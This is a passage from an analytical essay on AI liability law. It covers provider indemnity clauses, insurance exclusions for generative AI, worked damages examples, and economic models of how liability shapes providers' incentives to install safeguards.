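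A company that suffers such an intrusion does not need to rely on *Tarasoff*. The provider built the agents, ran them and failed to contain them, which is misfeasance on any view, and no user's decision comes between the carelessness and the damage. Computer crime statutes may be less help, because they usually require somebody to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and a court would have to decide whether an agent's behaviour can meet that requirement. The older tort of interfering with another's property is also limited. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent its staff thousands of unwanted emails, because the emails had not damaged or impaired its computers. A victim whose files the agents destroyed should meet that test, but one that spent heavily on investigating an intrusion that broke nothing might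 not.

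## Who pays in the end when a non-user wins?

A provider's contracts can't stop a non-user from collecting a judgment, but they can require someone else to reimburse the provider. Business customers usually promise to indemnify the provider, without a cap, against claims over the products they build on its models. That promise is worth only what the customer can pay, and since late 2025 insurers have been writing exclusions for this kind of claim. If the customer is small, the provider will probably bear most of the loss. The victim may bear it if a court finds that the provider was not liable.

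### What business customers promise

OpenAI introduced a new agreement for business customers on 31 May 2025, according to a post on its developer forum, *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025). It requires customers to defend and indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to their applications, to use that breaks the agreement, or to "Customer Content", which includes the model's output. The indemnity in OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* covered customers' prompts but not the output. A firm that built a chatbot was already responsible for claims about its application, so the change mostly affects businesses whose staff use ChatGPT directly. If a newspaper prints a false accusation that ChatGPT wrote, and the victim sues both the newspaper and OpenAI, the newspaper now has to cover OpenAI's losses.

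The agreement limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but the limit doesn't apply to either side's indemnity. OpenAI's indemnity covers only claims that its services or their output infringe intellectual property, so when a person is injured, only the customer has unlimited exposure. According to the tracking site ConductAtlas, OpenAI's current version is dated 1 January 2026 and was still in place in late October, with the same 12-month limit and an indemnity from OpenAI for intellectual property claims.

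Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer covers claims related to inputs, or to use that violates Anthropic's usage policy or a few other rules. It owes nothing to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. Ordinary negligence is not among these exceptions. Inputs include whatever the customer's own users type, so Anthropic could argue that a claim about a bad answer is "related to" the question that produced it. The customer would reply that the claim is about the answer, not the question.

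The widest promise by a customer is in Microsoft's *For Online Services*, the terms for its cloud products. It applies to "High-Risk Use", any use where a failure of the service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. The customer must cover all damages and legal fees from such use, including those from claims "that Microsoft was negligent in designing or providing" the service. Limitations elsewhere in the customer's contracts do not apply to this promise.

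| Provider | Claims the customer must cover | Claims the provider covers | Limit on the customer's indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Its applications, its prompts and output, use in breach of the agreement | Intellectual property | None |
| Anthropic | Inputs, use in breach of the usage policy | Intellectual property | None |
| Google Cloud | Its applications, data and projects, use in breach of the acceptable use policy | Intellectual property | None |
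| Microsoft | Any claim from a high-risk use, even one alleging Microsoft's negligence | Intellectual property | None |

The Google entry follows ConductAtlas' summary of the company's cloud terms. Google Cloud lists the generative AI services, including Gemini, that it covers with an additional indemnity. The providers' promises about intellectual property have conditions too. OpenAI withdraws its promise about output if, for example, the customer ignored its safety features, modified the output, or should have known that the output was infringing. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* makes protection for some services depend on safeguards the customer must install.

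These promises would not benefit the non-users in the earlier examples or the customers they sue, because assault, defamation and fake nudes are not infringement claims. However, a photographer might have an infringement claim over the colleague's picture.

Customers with enough bargaining power can get the indemnity removed. The version of OpenAI's agreement that the US government's purchasing agency approved on 30 April 2026 replaces the customer's indemnity with the word "Reserved". It also removes the liability limit for injury or death caused by the seller's negligence. Federal agencies generally can't make open-ended promises to pay, because Congress has to authorise their spending, so OpenAI had little choice if it wanted the business. A small software firm that clicks "I agree" is unlikely to get the same terms.

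### A clinic's chatbot

Suppose a software firm builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model and sells it to a clinic in California. A patient there asks the chatbot about her son's fever. It tells her that he can wait until Monday, and he suffers permanent brain damage. The son, who has never used the chatbot, sues through a guardian. He sues the clinic for malpractice, and he sues the firm and OpenAI for negligence and a defective product.

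None of the contracts limits what he can recover. A California statute does limit what health care providers owe for pain and suffering, to $470,000 in 2026 for a nonfatal injury, and it applies even to people who agreed to nothing. It would protect the clinic but not the two technology companies. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the whole loss is $5 million for lifelong care, which the statute doesn't limit.

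The clinic's malpractice insurer settles for $1 million, its policy limit. A jury finds both companies liable and assigns the firm three times as much fault as OpenAI. California makes every defendant liable for all the economic loss, so each company owes the boy the full remaining $4 million, and he can collect it from whichever has the money.

The liability limits affect only claims between the businesses. Suppose the firm's contract with the clinic limits its liability to a year's fees, $60,000. The clinic's insurer can then probably recover at most $60,000 of its $1 million by suing the firm. If the firm paid OpenAI $40,000 in the past year and claims that the model was faulty, it can recover at most that amount. But OpenAI can demand that the firm repay everything OpenAI has paid the boy, plus OpenAI's legal fees.

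What that demand adds is smaller than it looks. California law already allows a defendant that has paid more than its share to recover the excess from the others. Without any indemnity, OpenAI could seek $3 million of the $4 million from the firm. The contract lets it ask for the last million too, which is its own share of the fault. Leaving out legal costs, the results would be these:

| Situation | Clinic's insurer pays | Firm pays | OpenAI pays | Boy's unpaid loss |
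|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm has $10 million, no indemnity | $1m | $3m | $1m | None |
| Firm has $10 million, indemnity | $1m | $4m | Nothing | None |
| Firm has $1 million, no indemnity | $1m | $1m | $3m | None |
| Firm has $1 million, indemnity | $1m | $1m | $3m | None |
| Firm has $1 million, OpenAI not liable | $1m | $1m or less | Nothing | $3m or more |

If the firm has only $1 million, the indemnity makes no difference to OpenAI, because the firm's own share of the fault would have used up that money anyway. The indemnity helps OpenAI when the customer can pay more than its share, such as a bank or a hospital group, but those customers are also the most able to negotiate it away.

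The boy is worst off in the last row, where the jury or the judge finds that OpenAI was not liable, perhaps because the firm had changed the model's instructions so much. The indemnity can then leave him slightly worse off, because the firm promised to defend OpenAI and so owes its legal bill. If that bill is $500,000 and the firm goes bankrupt with $1 million, the boy's $4 million claim and OpenAI's claim would normally share the money in proportion to their size, giving him about $889,000 and OpenAI about $111,000. If the firm had already paid OpenAI's lawyers during the case, only $500,000 would be left for him. Bankruptcy law protects him better when OpenAI is liable alongside the firm, because it generally ranks a co-defendant's claim for reimbursement behind the victim's until the victim has been paid in full.

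Under OpenAI's agreement, whoever pays also runs the defence, so the firm would have "sole control" of it, including the choice of lawyers. It would need OpenAI's consent only for a settlement that made OpenAI admit liability. It is hard to imagine OpenAI letting a company with $1 million run a case about whether its model is defective. OpenAI may hire its own lawyers at its own expense, or not invoke the indemnity until the case is over. Under Anthropic's version, the customer has to cover a settlement only if the customer approved it, which makes the indemnity less useful to a provider that wants to settle quietly.

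If Anthropic were the provider, the firm might have a better argument that it owed nothing, because Anthropic's indemnity does not cover every claim about an application. But Anthropic's usage policy has required a qualified professional to review medical guidance before it reaches a consumer. If the clinic's chatbot answered the mother directly, the firm probably broke that rule and triggered the indemnity. OpenAI's current service terms contain a similar warning that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Under Microsoft's terms, the chatbot would almost certainly count as a high-risk use.

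Under the AI agreements, the company that made the most important component collects from the company that bought it. American product law usually does the opposite. A Texas statute, for example, makes manufacturers, including component makers, reimburse a seller that loses a product liability case without having been at fault. The rule reflects the idea that the maker knows most about the product and can best fix it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the firm, unlike a shop that sells a ladder, also designed something, but the clinic is in much the same position as the shop.

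### When courts refuse to enforce an indemnity

American courts generally enforce indemnities between businesses, but they are more reluctant when the company seeking payment was itself careless. In *Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008), the California Supreme Court repeated that a clause must be particularly clear before it makes one company pay for another's active negligence, and that courts interpret it in favor of the company being asked to pay. Texas has a stricter rule. Since *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), a company there can't collect for its own negligence unless the contract specifically states that the indemnity covers it.

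OpenAI's clause doesn't mention OpenAI's negligence. In the clinic example this could be decisive, because the indemnity added only one thing to ordinary California law, the million dollars that the jury attributed to OpenAI's own fault. If that fault was active carelessness, such as releasing a model that OpenAI knew gave dangerous medical advice, a California court might well refuse to make OpenAI's customer pay it. But in *Rossmoor Sanitation v. Pylon* (1975), the same court let a property owner collect from its contractor after a trench collapsed on workers, although the owner had also been negligent and the clause didn't address that. The court looked at what the parties had intended and how the accident happened. OpenAI could argue that a clause covering every claim about the customer's application was obviously meant to include claims that blame the model.

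Microsoft's lawyers seem to have drafted their clause with this rule in mind, since the clause names both strict liability and negligence. A customer's best remaining argument may be a factual one, that its use wasn't high-risk because a failure of its product could not have been expected to injure anyone seriously.

Whether a provider can enforce an indemnity for its own gross negligence is harder to predict. California's courts refuse to enforce releases for gross negligence, but an indemnity is different because the victim still gets paid and the only question is which company pays. New York's highest court reasoned along those lines in *Austro v. Niagara Mohawk* (1985), holding that public policy forbids an indemnity only where it covers intentionally caused harm. California's Civil Code voids a promise to indemnify someone for a future act that the person knows is unlawful when doing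 it. A provider found to have ignored repeated internal warnings might therefore still collect from its customer in New York, while in California the answer would depend on how a court classified its conduct. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer would have a contractual defence if the claim arose from Anthropic's wilful misconduct.

Punitive damages will probably stay with the provider. California does not allow insurers to cover them, because a defendant isn't punished if someone else pays, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a customer's promise to reimburse the provider. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also excludes punitive and consequential damages between the parties, without the exception for indemnities in its older terms. A customer that followed OpenAI's rules could therefore argue that it owes none of the punitive damages awarded against OpenAI. It might even argue that everything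 OpenAI pays a victim is a consequential loss, but a judge is unlikely to accept a reading that makes the indemnity meaningless.

Indemnities from individuals are easier to challenge. Anthropic's consumer terms require one from every user, while Google's general terms, in a clause that ConductAtlas quotes, require one only from business users. The clear-wording rule applies to Anthropic's clause, which does not mention Anthropic's negligence. A consumer could also argue that the clause is unconscionable because she clicked through a standard form and, in return for a $20 subscription, supposedly accepted a risk that could ruin her, while the company's own liability to her may be only $100.

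California's courts have some sympathy for that kind of argument. In *Lhotka v. Geographic Expeditions* (2010), a man died on a climbing trip, and the tour company's form limited what his family could recover and made them pay the company's legal costs if they sued. The appeal court refused to enforce the form's arbitration clause because the terms as a whole were so one-sided. The case concerned the customer's own claim, so it isn't direct authority on whether a customer must reimburse a company for someone else's claim, but a judge who disliked those terms would be unlikely to accept Anthropic's. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind a consumer.

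A provider would rarely gain much by winning this argument. If a man plans an assault with Claude and carries it out, he is likely to be in prison, and home insurance policies exclude injuries that the policyholder caused on purpose. Anthropic could already claim a share from him without the indemnity. A careless user, such as a man who passes on to his sister a dangerous dose that Claude suggested, is a better target because his home insurance may cover an accident. But a provider that sued its ordinary subscribers whenever its model injured their relatives would attract bad publicity. The lawsuit xAI brought against a user over abusive images carries less of that risk, because few people will object to a company pursuing someone accused of that.

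### Insurance

A business that has promised to cover an AI provider's losses may be able to pass them on to its insurer. Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure people outside the company. The standard policy excludes liability that a business took on by contract, except in contracts where it agrees to pay for bodily injury or property damage that another party's fault causes to an outsider. The firm's indemnity to OpenAI fits that exception fairly well. Software companies often still have a gap in coverage, because many general policies sold to them exclude their professional services, and the separate policies that cover mistakes in those services often exclude bodily injury.

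Insurers have also started to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Verisk, whose standard wording much of the American industry uses, prepared optional exclusions that insurers could add from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. A narrower one removes only the last category, which includes defamation and invasion of privacy. American courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly in insurance policies, so an insurer that had added the broad version could probably refuse to pay anything for the clinic's chatbot. The narrower one would affect a business whose chatbot defamed the councillor. It is less clear that either would apply to the family turned away over a screening score, because the exclusions define generative AI as systems that create content or responses, and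 some scoring software only ranks applicants.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions then. Berkley's wording went much further than Verisk's. In policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, it excluded claims based on any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI "by any person or entity". A literal reading could exclude a claim because the policyholder's supplier had used a chatbot somewhere in the work. The insurers mainly worried that one faulty model could injure people through thousands of customers at the same time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 losses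 at once.

These exclusions affect non-users more directly than anything in a provider's terms. Under California's Insurance Code, a person who wins a judgment for bodily injury can sue the defendant's insurer to collect it, but only within the policy's terms and limits. If the firm's policy excludes generative AI, the boy can't collect from the insurer, even though he never agreed to the exclusion. The firm still owes him the full judgment, but if it is insolvent, he will probably recover little of it.

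Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re, a German reinsurance company, has sold cover for underperforming AI since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays damages and legal costs when a company is sued over an AI tool's mistakes. The same year, Google arranged for Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re to offer AI cover to its cloud customers.

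Armilla's policy pays only if the tool has performed worse than the insurer originally expected. The *Financial Times* gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent. A medical chatbot that had always been wrong 5 per cent of the time would not have got worse when it told the mother to wait until Monday, so the firm might have no claim. Such a policy suits a business worried about a tool going wrong unexpectedly, but it is a poor match for an indemnity that covers every claim related to the application, whether or not the model was working as usual.

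A careful customer would therefore compare its insurance policy with its indemnity before launching the product, and ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers the indemnity. If it had the bargaining power, it could also refuse to give an indemnity larger than its insurance. Construction companies address this problem by requiring subcontractors to carry insurance and to name the construction company on the policy. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has no such requirement, so OpenAI accepts an unlimited indemnity from each customer without checking that the customer could pay it. That makes some sense if OpenAI sees the clause mostly as a way to discourage customers from blaming it, and expects to pay large judgments itself.

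Providers can't count on much insurance of their own for those judgments. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books cost five times that $300 million. According to the same report, both companies had considered using investors' money to settle claims. If a court awarded the Tumbler Ridge families several hundred million dollars, no business customer's indemnity would cover it, because the shooter had an ordinary ChatGPT account. OpenAI's consumer terms don't require individuals to indemnify the company either, so OpenAI and its owners would bear most of the cost.

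## Does shifting risk by contract weaken the incentive to prevent harm?

Shifting risk by contract can weaken a provider's incentive to protect non-users, but how much depends on who takes on the risk. If customers promise to cover a provider's losses but can't afford to, the provider bears most of them, so it still has a financial reason to prevent accidents. The incentive weakens more when customers can pay but can't judge how safe the model is. Weak tort claims may matter more than either factor, because a provider that expects to beat most victims in court would save little by protecting them, regardless of its contracts.

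### When a waiver does no harm

Suppose a chatbot's mistakes cost each user $10 a year on average, and a safeguard that costs the provider $3 per user would halve that loss. A provider that had to compensate its users would install the safeguard, because it would save $5 for every $3 it spent. If the users had waived their claims, the provider could still install it and raise its price by $4, leaving both sides $1 better off. If the safeguard cost $6 per user, it would not be worth installing under either arrangement. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain easily and know what they are bargaining over, they will reach an efficient arrangement whoever the law first holds responsible for the loss.

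Users therefore need to know how often the chatbot fails, and few could estimate that. Even if they all knew, a different problem would remain, according to *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2019). The paper models a monopolist that sells one version of a product to buyers who can see how safe it is and who care only about average gains and losses. In the model, courts enforce every contract as written, and accidents hurt only buyers. Heavier users have more accidents but may also benefit more from the product, and the seller can't tell who they are.

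If heavy use adds more benefit than risk, the buyer closest to walking away is a light user, who cares little about safety. The seller sets the level of safety to suit that buyer, so it spends too little. It also disclaims liability, because compensation would go mostly to heavy users, whom it would rather charge more. If heavy use adds more risk than benefit, the seller accepts some or all of the liability and spends the right amount on safety.

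In the model, a buyer of type *x* has an accident with probability π*x*, loses *h* in each accident and gains *bx* from heavier use. The seller disclaims liability when *b* exceeds π\*\**h*, where π\*\* is the efficient value of π. Suppose *h* is 1, *x* is spread evenly between ½ and 1, and each unit costs π + 1/π to make. The efficient π is then about 0.76, but a seller facing a large enough *b* chooses about 0.82. Accidents are therefore 8 per cent more frequent than is efficient.

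A law requiring full compensation corrects this, although Hua and Spier find that a smaller payment is better if higher prices would drive some buyers away. Competition does not reliably correct it. In Choi and Spier (2014), *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?*, competing firms try to attract low-risk customers by cutting both their prices and the damages they promise.

AI services have heavy and light users too. A company that runs a coding agent all day gains more from it than an occasional user does, and is more exposed to its mistakes. The case for letting providers cap what they owe their own users is therefore weaker than Coase's argument suggests, though still reasonable.

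### Why the argument fails for outsiders

The assaulted neighbour can't bargain with the provider, because she doesn't know that a stranger is using its chatbot to plan an attack on her. Her injury is an externalized harm, one that falls on somebody outside the transaction, so the provider and its user have no reason to include it in the price unless the law makes them pay for it. If the $10 a year in the chatbot example fell on strangers who could not sue, no user would pay $4 extra for a safeguard that protected somebody else, and the provider would not install it.

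Even Polinsky and Shavell, well-known sceptics of product liability, make an exception for outsiders. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) weighs the benefits of liability (safer products, prices that reflect risk, and compensation) against its costs. It assumes that courts apply the law without bias and leaves out fairness. It concludes that liability to customers often isn't worth having for widely sold products such as cars and drugs. Buyers and regulators already push manufacturers towards safety, and insurance already pays for many injuries. For every dollar that reaches a victim, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

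The pressure from buyers largely disappears when the victim is a stranger. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a pizza parlour, which would lose business if its pizzas poisoned customers but probably not if its delivery vehicles hit pedestrians. They also note that Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to $23.6 billion in the next, but this isn't strong evidence because oil prices could easily explain the rise. A customer who knows that a restaurant's food is risky will eat there less often, but she won't take injured pedestrians into account unless liability raises the price of her pizza.

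Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) strongly criticised the article in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) replied in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* that their claim was about many products, especially widely sold ones. That dispute is mainly about customers. Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger for strangers, though they still count the legal costs against it.

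### When the person who is liable can't pay

Liability gives people little incentive to prevent harm if they are judgment-proof, meaning they lack the assets or insurance to pay for the harm they cause. According to Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000.

In his model, only injurers can make accidents less likely, by taking care, and every accident causes the same loss, which is greater than the injurer's assets. If care costs *x*, the probability of an accident is *p(x)* and the loss is *L*, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p(x)L*. Under strict liability, an injurer with assets *y* who cares only about his average costs minimises *x* + *p(x)y*. The smaller his assets, the less care he takes, and if they are small enough he takes none. He will also take part in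 risky activities too often. The problem is less severe under negligence, because an injurer who takes proper care escapes liability, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely.

Voluntary insurance doesn't solve this. A person with $30,000 in assets may sensibly refuse to buy $100,000 of cover, because 70% of the premium would go toward losses he wouldn't otherwise have to pay. Shavell considers making insurance compulsory, but that could make people less careful if insurers can't observe how careful they are. Another remedy is to extend liability to someone who has assets and can control the injurer. An AI provider often has assets and some control, because it can change the model or suspend an account.

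In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) study who should be liable when customers harm other people with products such as guns. They assume that the market is perfectly competitive, customers can see a product's safety features, manufacturers can pay any judgment, and courts compensate every victim at no cost. They also assume that both the manufacturer and the customer can reduce the risk. In their model, customers who can pay in full should be solely liable, because they will then be careful and will pay extra for safe products. If customers can't pay in full, the best strict liability rule makes them pay what they can and the manufacturer pay the rest. Together they then bear the whole loss, so they have a joint reason to choose the right safety features.

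### A safeguard that costs $3 million

An invented example shows how much an indemnity changes the incentive to prevent harm. A provider has 1,000 business customers, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance every year of causing an outsider $10 million of harm through the provider's model. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A safeguard that only the provider can build would cost $3 million a year and halve the risk, preventing $5 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth having.

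| Who pays the victims | Expected yearly cost without the safeguard | Expected yearly cost with it, including the $3 million | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, in full | $10m to the provider | $8m | Provider installs it |
| Customers only, with $1 million each | $1m to the customers | $3.5m | Nobody buys it |
| Provider, with an indemnity from those customers | $9m to the provider | $7.5m | Provider installs it |
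| Provider, with an indemnity from customers who can pay in full | $10m to the customers | $8m | Customers buy it if they can see its value |
| Provider, under a $100 cap that binds victims | $100 to the provider | About $3m | Provider doesn't install it |

If only the customers are liable and each has $1 million, each expects to pay $1,000 a year. The safeguard would save each customer $500 but cost $3,000, so the provider couldn't sell it to them. Outsiders would bear $9 million of the expected $10 million in harm.

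Under strict liability, a customer would need $6 million before the safeguard paid for itself. If a court would treat going without the safeguard as negligent, $3 million would be enough, because a customer who bought it would owe nothing. Shavell makes this point about negligence.

If the provider is liable too, an indemnity from the same customers does little to weaken its incentive to prevent harm. After an accident, the provider pays the victim $10 million and recovers at most $1 million. The safeguard saves it $4.5 million a year, which is still more than it costs. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability for the most advanced AI, objects that developers use business contracts to push liability onto smaller firms. This is a serious problem for a small firm that goes bankrupt, but a smaller firm can reimburse the developer less, so the contract weakens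 the developer's incentive less.

Customers who can pay in full each expect to reimburse the provider $10,000 a year, and the safeguard would cut that to $5,000. It costs $3,000 per customer, so the provider could charge each of them, say, $4,000 extra for it and both sides would gain. But the provider itself saves nothing by installing the safeguard, so its incentive depends on whether customers can see what the safeguard does. If they believe the risk is 1 in 2,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, they will value the safeguard at $2,500 and refuse to pay $3,000 for it.

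In this example, an indemnity removes the provider's own reason to install the safeguard once each customer can pay about $4 million, as a bank or a hospital group could. Such customers need good information about the model unless they negotiate the indemnity away. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, similarly argues that transparency rules and outside evaluations help companies allocate liability efficiently through indemnities.

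If the $100 cap bound victims, liability would give the provider almost no incentive to prevent harm. The provider would expect to pay $100 a year for $10 million of harm, and spending $3 million on prevention would save it only $50. Courts have not allowed a clause between a provider and its user to limit a stranger's claim in this way, which is probably the most important thing the law does here to preserve the incentive.

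The example leaves out what the customers could do. A clinic may be able to prevent an accident cheaply by having a nurse check the chatbot's advice, but it has less reason to do so if the provider always pays for the harm. An indemnity can therefore improve safety by giving the customer a financial stake in preventing accidents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to everyone involved in running an AI agent. When several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule that leaves one with nothing to lose encourages it to do too little.

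### Weak claims can matter more than the terms

The example so far assumes that the provider pays every victim in full. In practice some victims don't sue, some can't prove what happened, and some lose because a court finds that the provider owed them no duty. Suppose there is no indemnity, and the provider expects to pay only a share *s* of the harm. The safeguard then saves the provider *s* × $5 million, so the provider will spend $3 million on it only if *s* is at least 60 per cent.

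If 70 per cent of victims sued and 80 per cent of those won in full, the provider would pay for 56 per cent of the harm. The safeguard would then save it $2.8 million, too little to justify installing it, even though no contract had reduced anybody's claim. Adding an indemnity from the customers with $1 million each would raise the threshold for installing the safeguard from 60 to about 67 per cent, which would change the provider's decision only if it expected to pay for between 60 and 67 per cent of the harm. A ruling that providers owe no duty to a violent user's victims would matter far more, because it could reduce the provider's share to almost nothing in those cases.

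The 60 per cent figure applies only to this safeguard. One that cost $1 million and prevented the same harm would be worth installing at 20 per cent, so weak claims discourage the more expensive precautions first. Punitive damages strengthen the incentive to take precautions. In the Autopilot case, Tesla's total liability was nearly twice the jury's estimate of the victims' losses. A provider that expected to pay double the harm would spend up to $10 million on a safeguard that prevented only $5 million of harm.

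### Reputation and regulation

An AI provider can have reasons other than liability to prevent harm. Polinsky and Shavell are right that a pizza parlour's customers may not care about pedestrians, but an AI provider's business customers often have their own reasons to care about harm to strangers. A newspaper won't want a model that defames people, because the newspaper could be sued or embarrassed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes this incentive in a model where a provider sells access to several competing firms. The provider isn't liable for accidents and suffers no direct damage to its reputation, but the firms bear safety-related costs and will pay for a safer AI model. In such a market, a stranger's injury would presumably give the provider a reason to improve safety only as far as it cost the firms something.

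The threat of reputational damage can make up for a weak legal claim. If the provider in the worked example expected to pay for only 40 per cent of the harm, it would still install the safeguard if each accident also lost it $2 million of business. This only works if people find out about the accident and connect it with the provider. The Tumbler Ridge shooting attracted worldwide attention, but a family turned away over a screening score may never learn which company's model produced it. The effects of reputation and liability are also hard to separate. OpenAI was facing both lawsuits and bad publicity over the shooting when it published its community safety commitments, and either could have prompted them.

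A regulation requiring the safeguard would get it installed even if customers couldn't afford to pay damages or victims were unlikely to win in court. But the regulator would have to know roughly what the safeguard costs and how much harm it prevents, and Hay and Spier think manufacturers usually know more about that than regulators do. Shavell adds that a company that follows the rules doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it may still do too much of a risky activity.

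Regulation has its clearest advantage over liability when the provider is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua model AI products that can cause both ordinary accidents and extreme harm too large for full liability to be practical. They find that making companies pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can be worthwhile, because it discourages them from giving products too much autonomy. In another version of the paper, they conclude that regulation can do better than liability when research is aimed at reducing the extreme risk.

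### Should contracts allocate most AI risk?

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, would give contracts a much larger role. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, traces how American liability moved from contract to tort. In Part II, he argues that contracts are the best way for parties who deal with each other to divide foreseeable losses. He complains of the "casino dynamics" of tort lawsuits, in which a few lucky claimants win large sums.

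Ball imagines AI systems that negotiate a separate contract for each business customer. A florist might get a generous indemnity from the provider, and a hospital a much smaller one. The contracts could also include compensation for outsiders, and legislators could set minimum terms. In return, participating companies would be protected from tort claims. He excludes catastrophic risks, such as an accidental pandemic, and accepts that the arrangement would need a statute.

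Readers replied in the comments on Hyperdimensional that this doesn't settle the hardest cases. One wrote that a bystander has no obligation to contract with an AI company, and that any terms she would accept depend on what she could claim without a contract. The same reader argued that leaving her to bear the loss is also a policy choice, and an inefficient one, because the developer can make its product safer and she can't. Another asked who should pay when a user with no money misuses a model, since the victim has no contract with the developer. Ball answered that AI safety advocates are too preoccupied with harm to outsiders, that contracts can deal with some of it, and that the evidence is doubtful that tort liability makes companies safer.

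The worked example suggests why outsiders would depend on the minimum terms in Ball's system. A promise to compensate victims in full would cost about $10,000 per customer a year without the safeguard, or $8,000 with it. A customer with $1 million faces an expected liability of only $1,000, so it has no financial reason to pay for the promise, and a competent AI negotiator would turn it down. Legislators would have to require compensation and set it high enough to make the safeguard worthwhile for the provider. Contracts could then carry out that requirement.

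Ball's later proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is narrower. It would protect developers that join a system of private oversight from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. They would remain liable under statutes, and for harm from their own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from the company's internal systems. The owner of servers damaged by a provider's own agents could therefore still sue the developer, but the assaulted neighbour could not. The neighbour's protection would depend on how good the private overseers were. Ball also suggests a milder version, in which courts would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The Institute for Law & AI considers such protections risky while nobody knows how dangerous AI will be or which precautions work.

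### Could liability make providers too careful?

Hay and Spier show how manufacturer liability can backfire. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, and 99 per cent of buyers are harmless and value it at $12.99. The other 1 per cent value it at $310.01, and each causes $300 of harm that they cannot pay for. If only buyers are liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. If the manufacturer is liable, it must charge at least $13 to cover the average harm of $3 per buyer, so the harmless buyers leave. The price then rises to $310 because only the dangerous buyers remain. For every 100 original buyers, the total gain to society falls from about $296 to one cent.

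This is a real concern for AI, because most users are harmless and a provider can't easily spot a dangerous one at sign-up. But in the example, nobody can reduce the harm, whereas an AI provider can change its model, watch for threats and suspend accounts after the sale. The result also depends on harmless buyers being more sensitive to price than dangerous ones. If the dangerous buyers were more sensitive, a higher price would drive them away first, and manufacturer liability would work better than leaving buyers solely liable.

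Another worry is that companies bear the costs of their mistakes but don't receive all the benefits of their products. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence to stricter rules partly because it lets courts consider those wider benefits. But according to a summary of his article in The ALI Adviser, he thinks tort has basic flaws as a tool of AI governance that no change in doctrine could cure. He had earlier argued, with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, that tort should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

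The law professor Gabriel Weil disagrees, arguing in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability addresses the central problem directly. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he writes that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable AI, while outsiders who had no choice bear most of the risk. He concedes that liability can't by itself solve problems that call for a public good. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he responds to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas, who fears that different liability rules in each state would slow innovation and hurt smaller developers.

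The disagreement over benefits seems to depend on the kind of harm. When a chatbot defames a councillor, it is hard to see any wider benefit that would justify leaving her uncompensated. But a provider liable for every mistake might withdraw a medical model that occasionally gives bad advice, even if it helps millions of people who pay nothing and does far more good than harm. Negligence suits the medical case better than liability for every mistake, provided that judges and juries can tell which precautions were reasonable.

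Liability can also discourage the precautions it is meant to encourage. If courts treated every failure of a safety filter as a defect, a company might face less legal risk without one. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls this the "perfection tax". He would avoid it by asking whether the filter performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. That test is easier to apply to a user than to a bystander who received no warning and had no expectations about the filter.

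Legal costs are a separate objection, and the most direct answer is to make compensation cheaper. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* sketches a federal scheme like workers' compensation for some kinds of AI, with fixed benefits and an administrative body in place of courts. Victims would lose their state tort claims for covered harms but would no longer need to prove negligence. A provider that expected to pay for nearly every injury would have a stronger reason to prevent injuries, as long as the fixed benefits were close to the real losses.

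## What does the evidence show about liability and safety?

The argument that liability makes products safer assumes that companies take more care when they expect to pay for harm. None of the surveys of AI contracts measured whether providers with stronger disclaimers do less safety work. That would be hard to measure because nearly all the products have similar disclaimers.

The closest evidence comes from fields other than AI. Researchers have counted accidents before and after legislatures and courts changed how easily people could sue drivers, bars, doctors and manufacturers.

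### Drivers and bars

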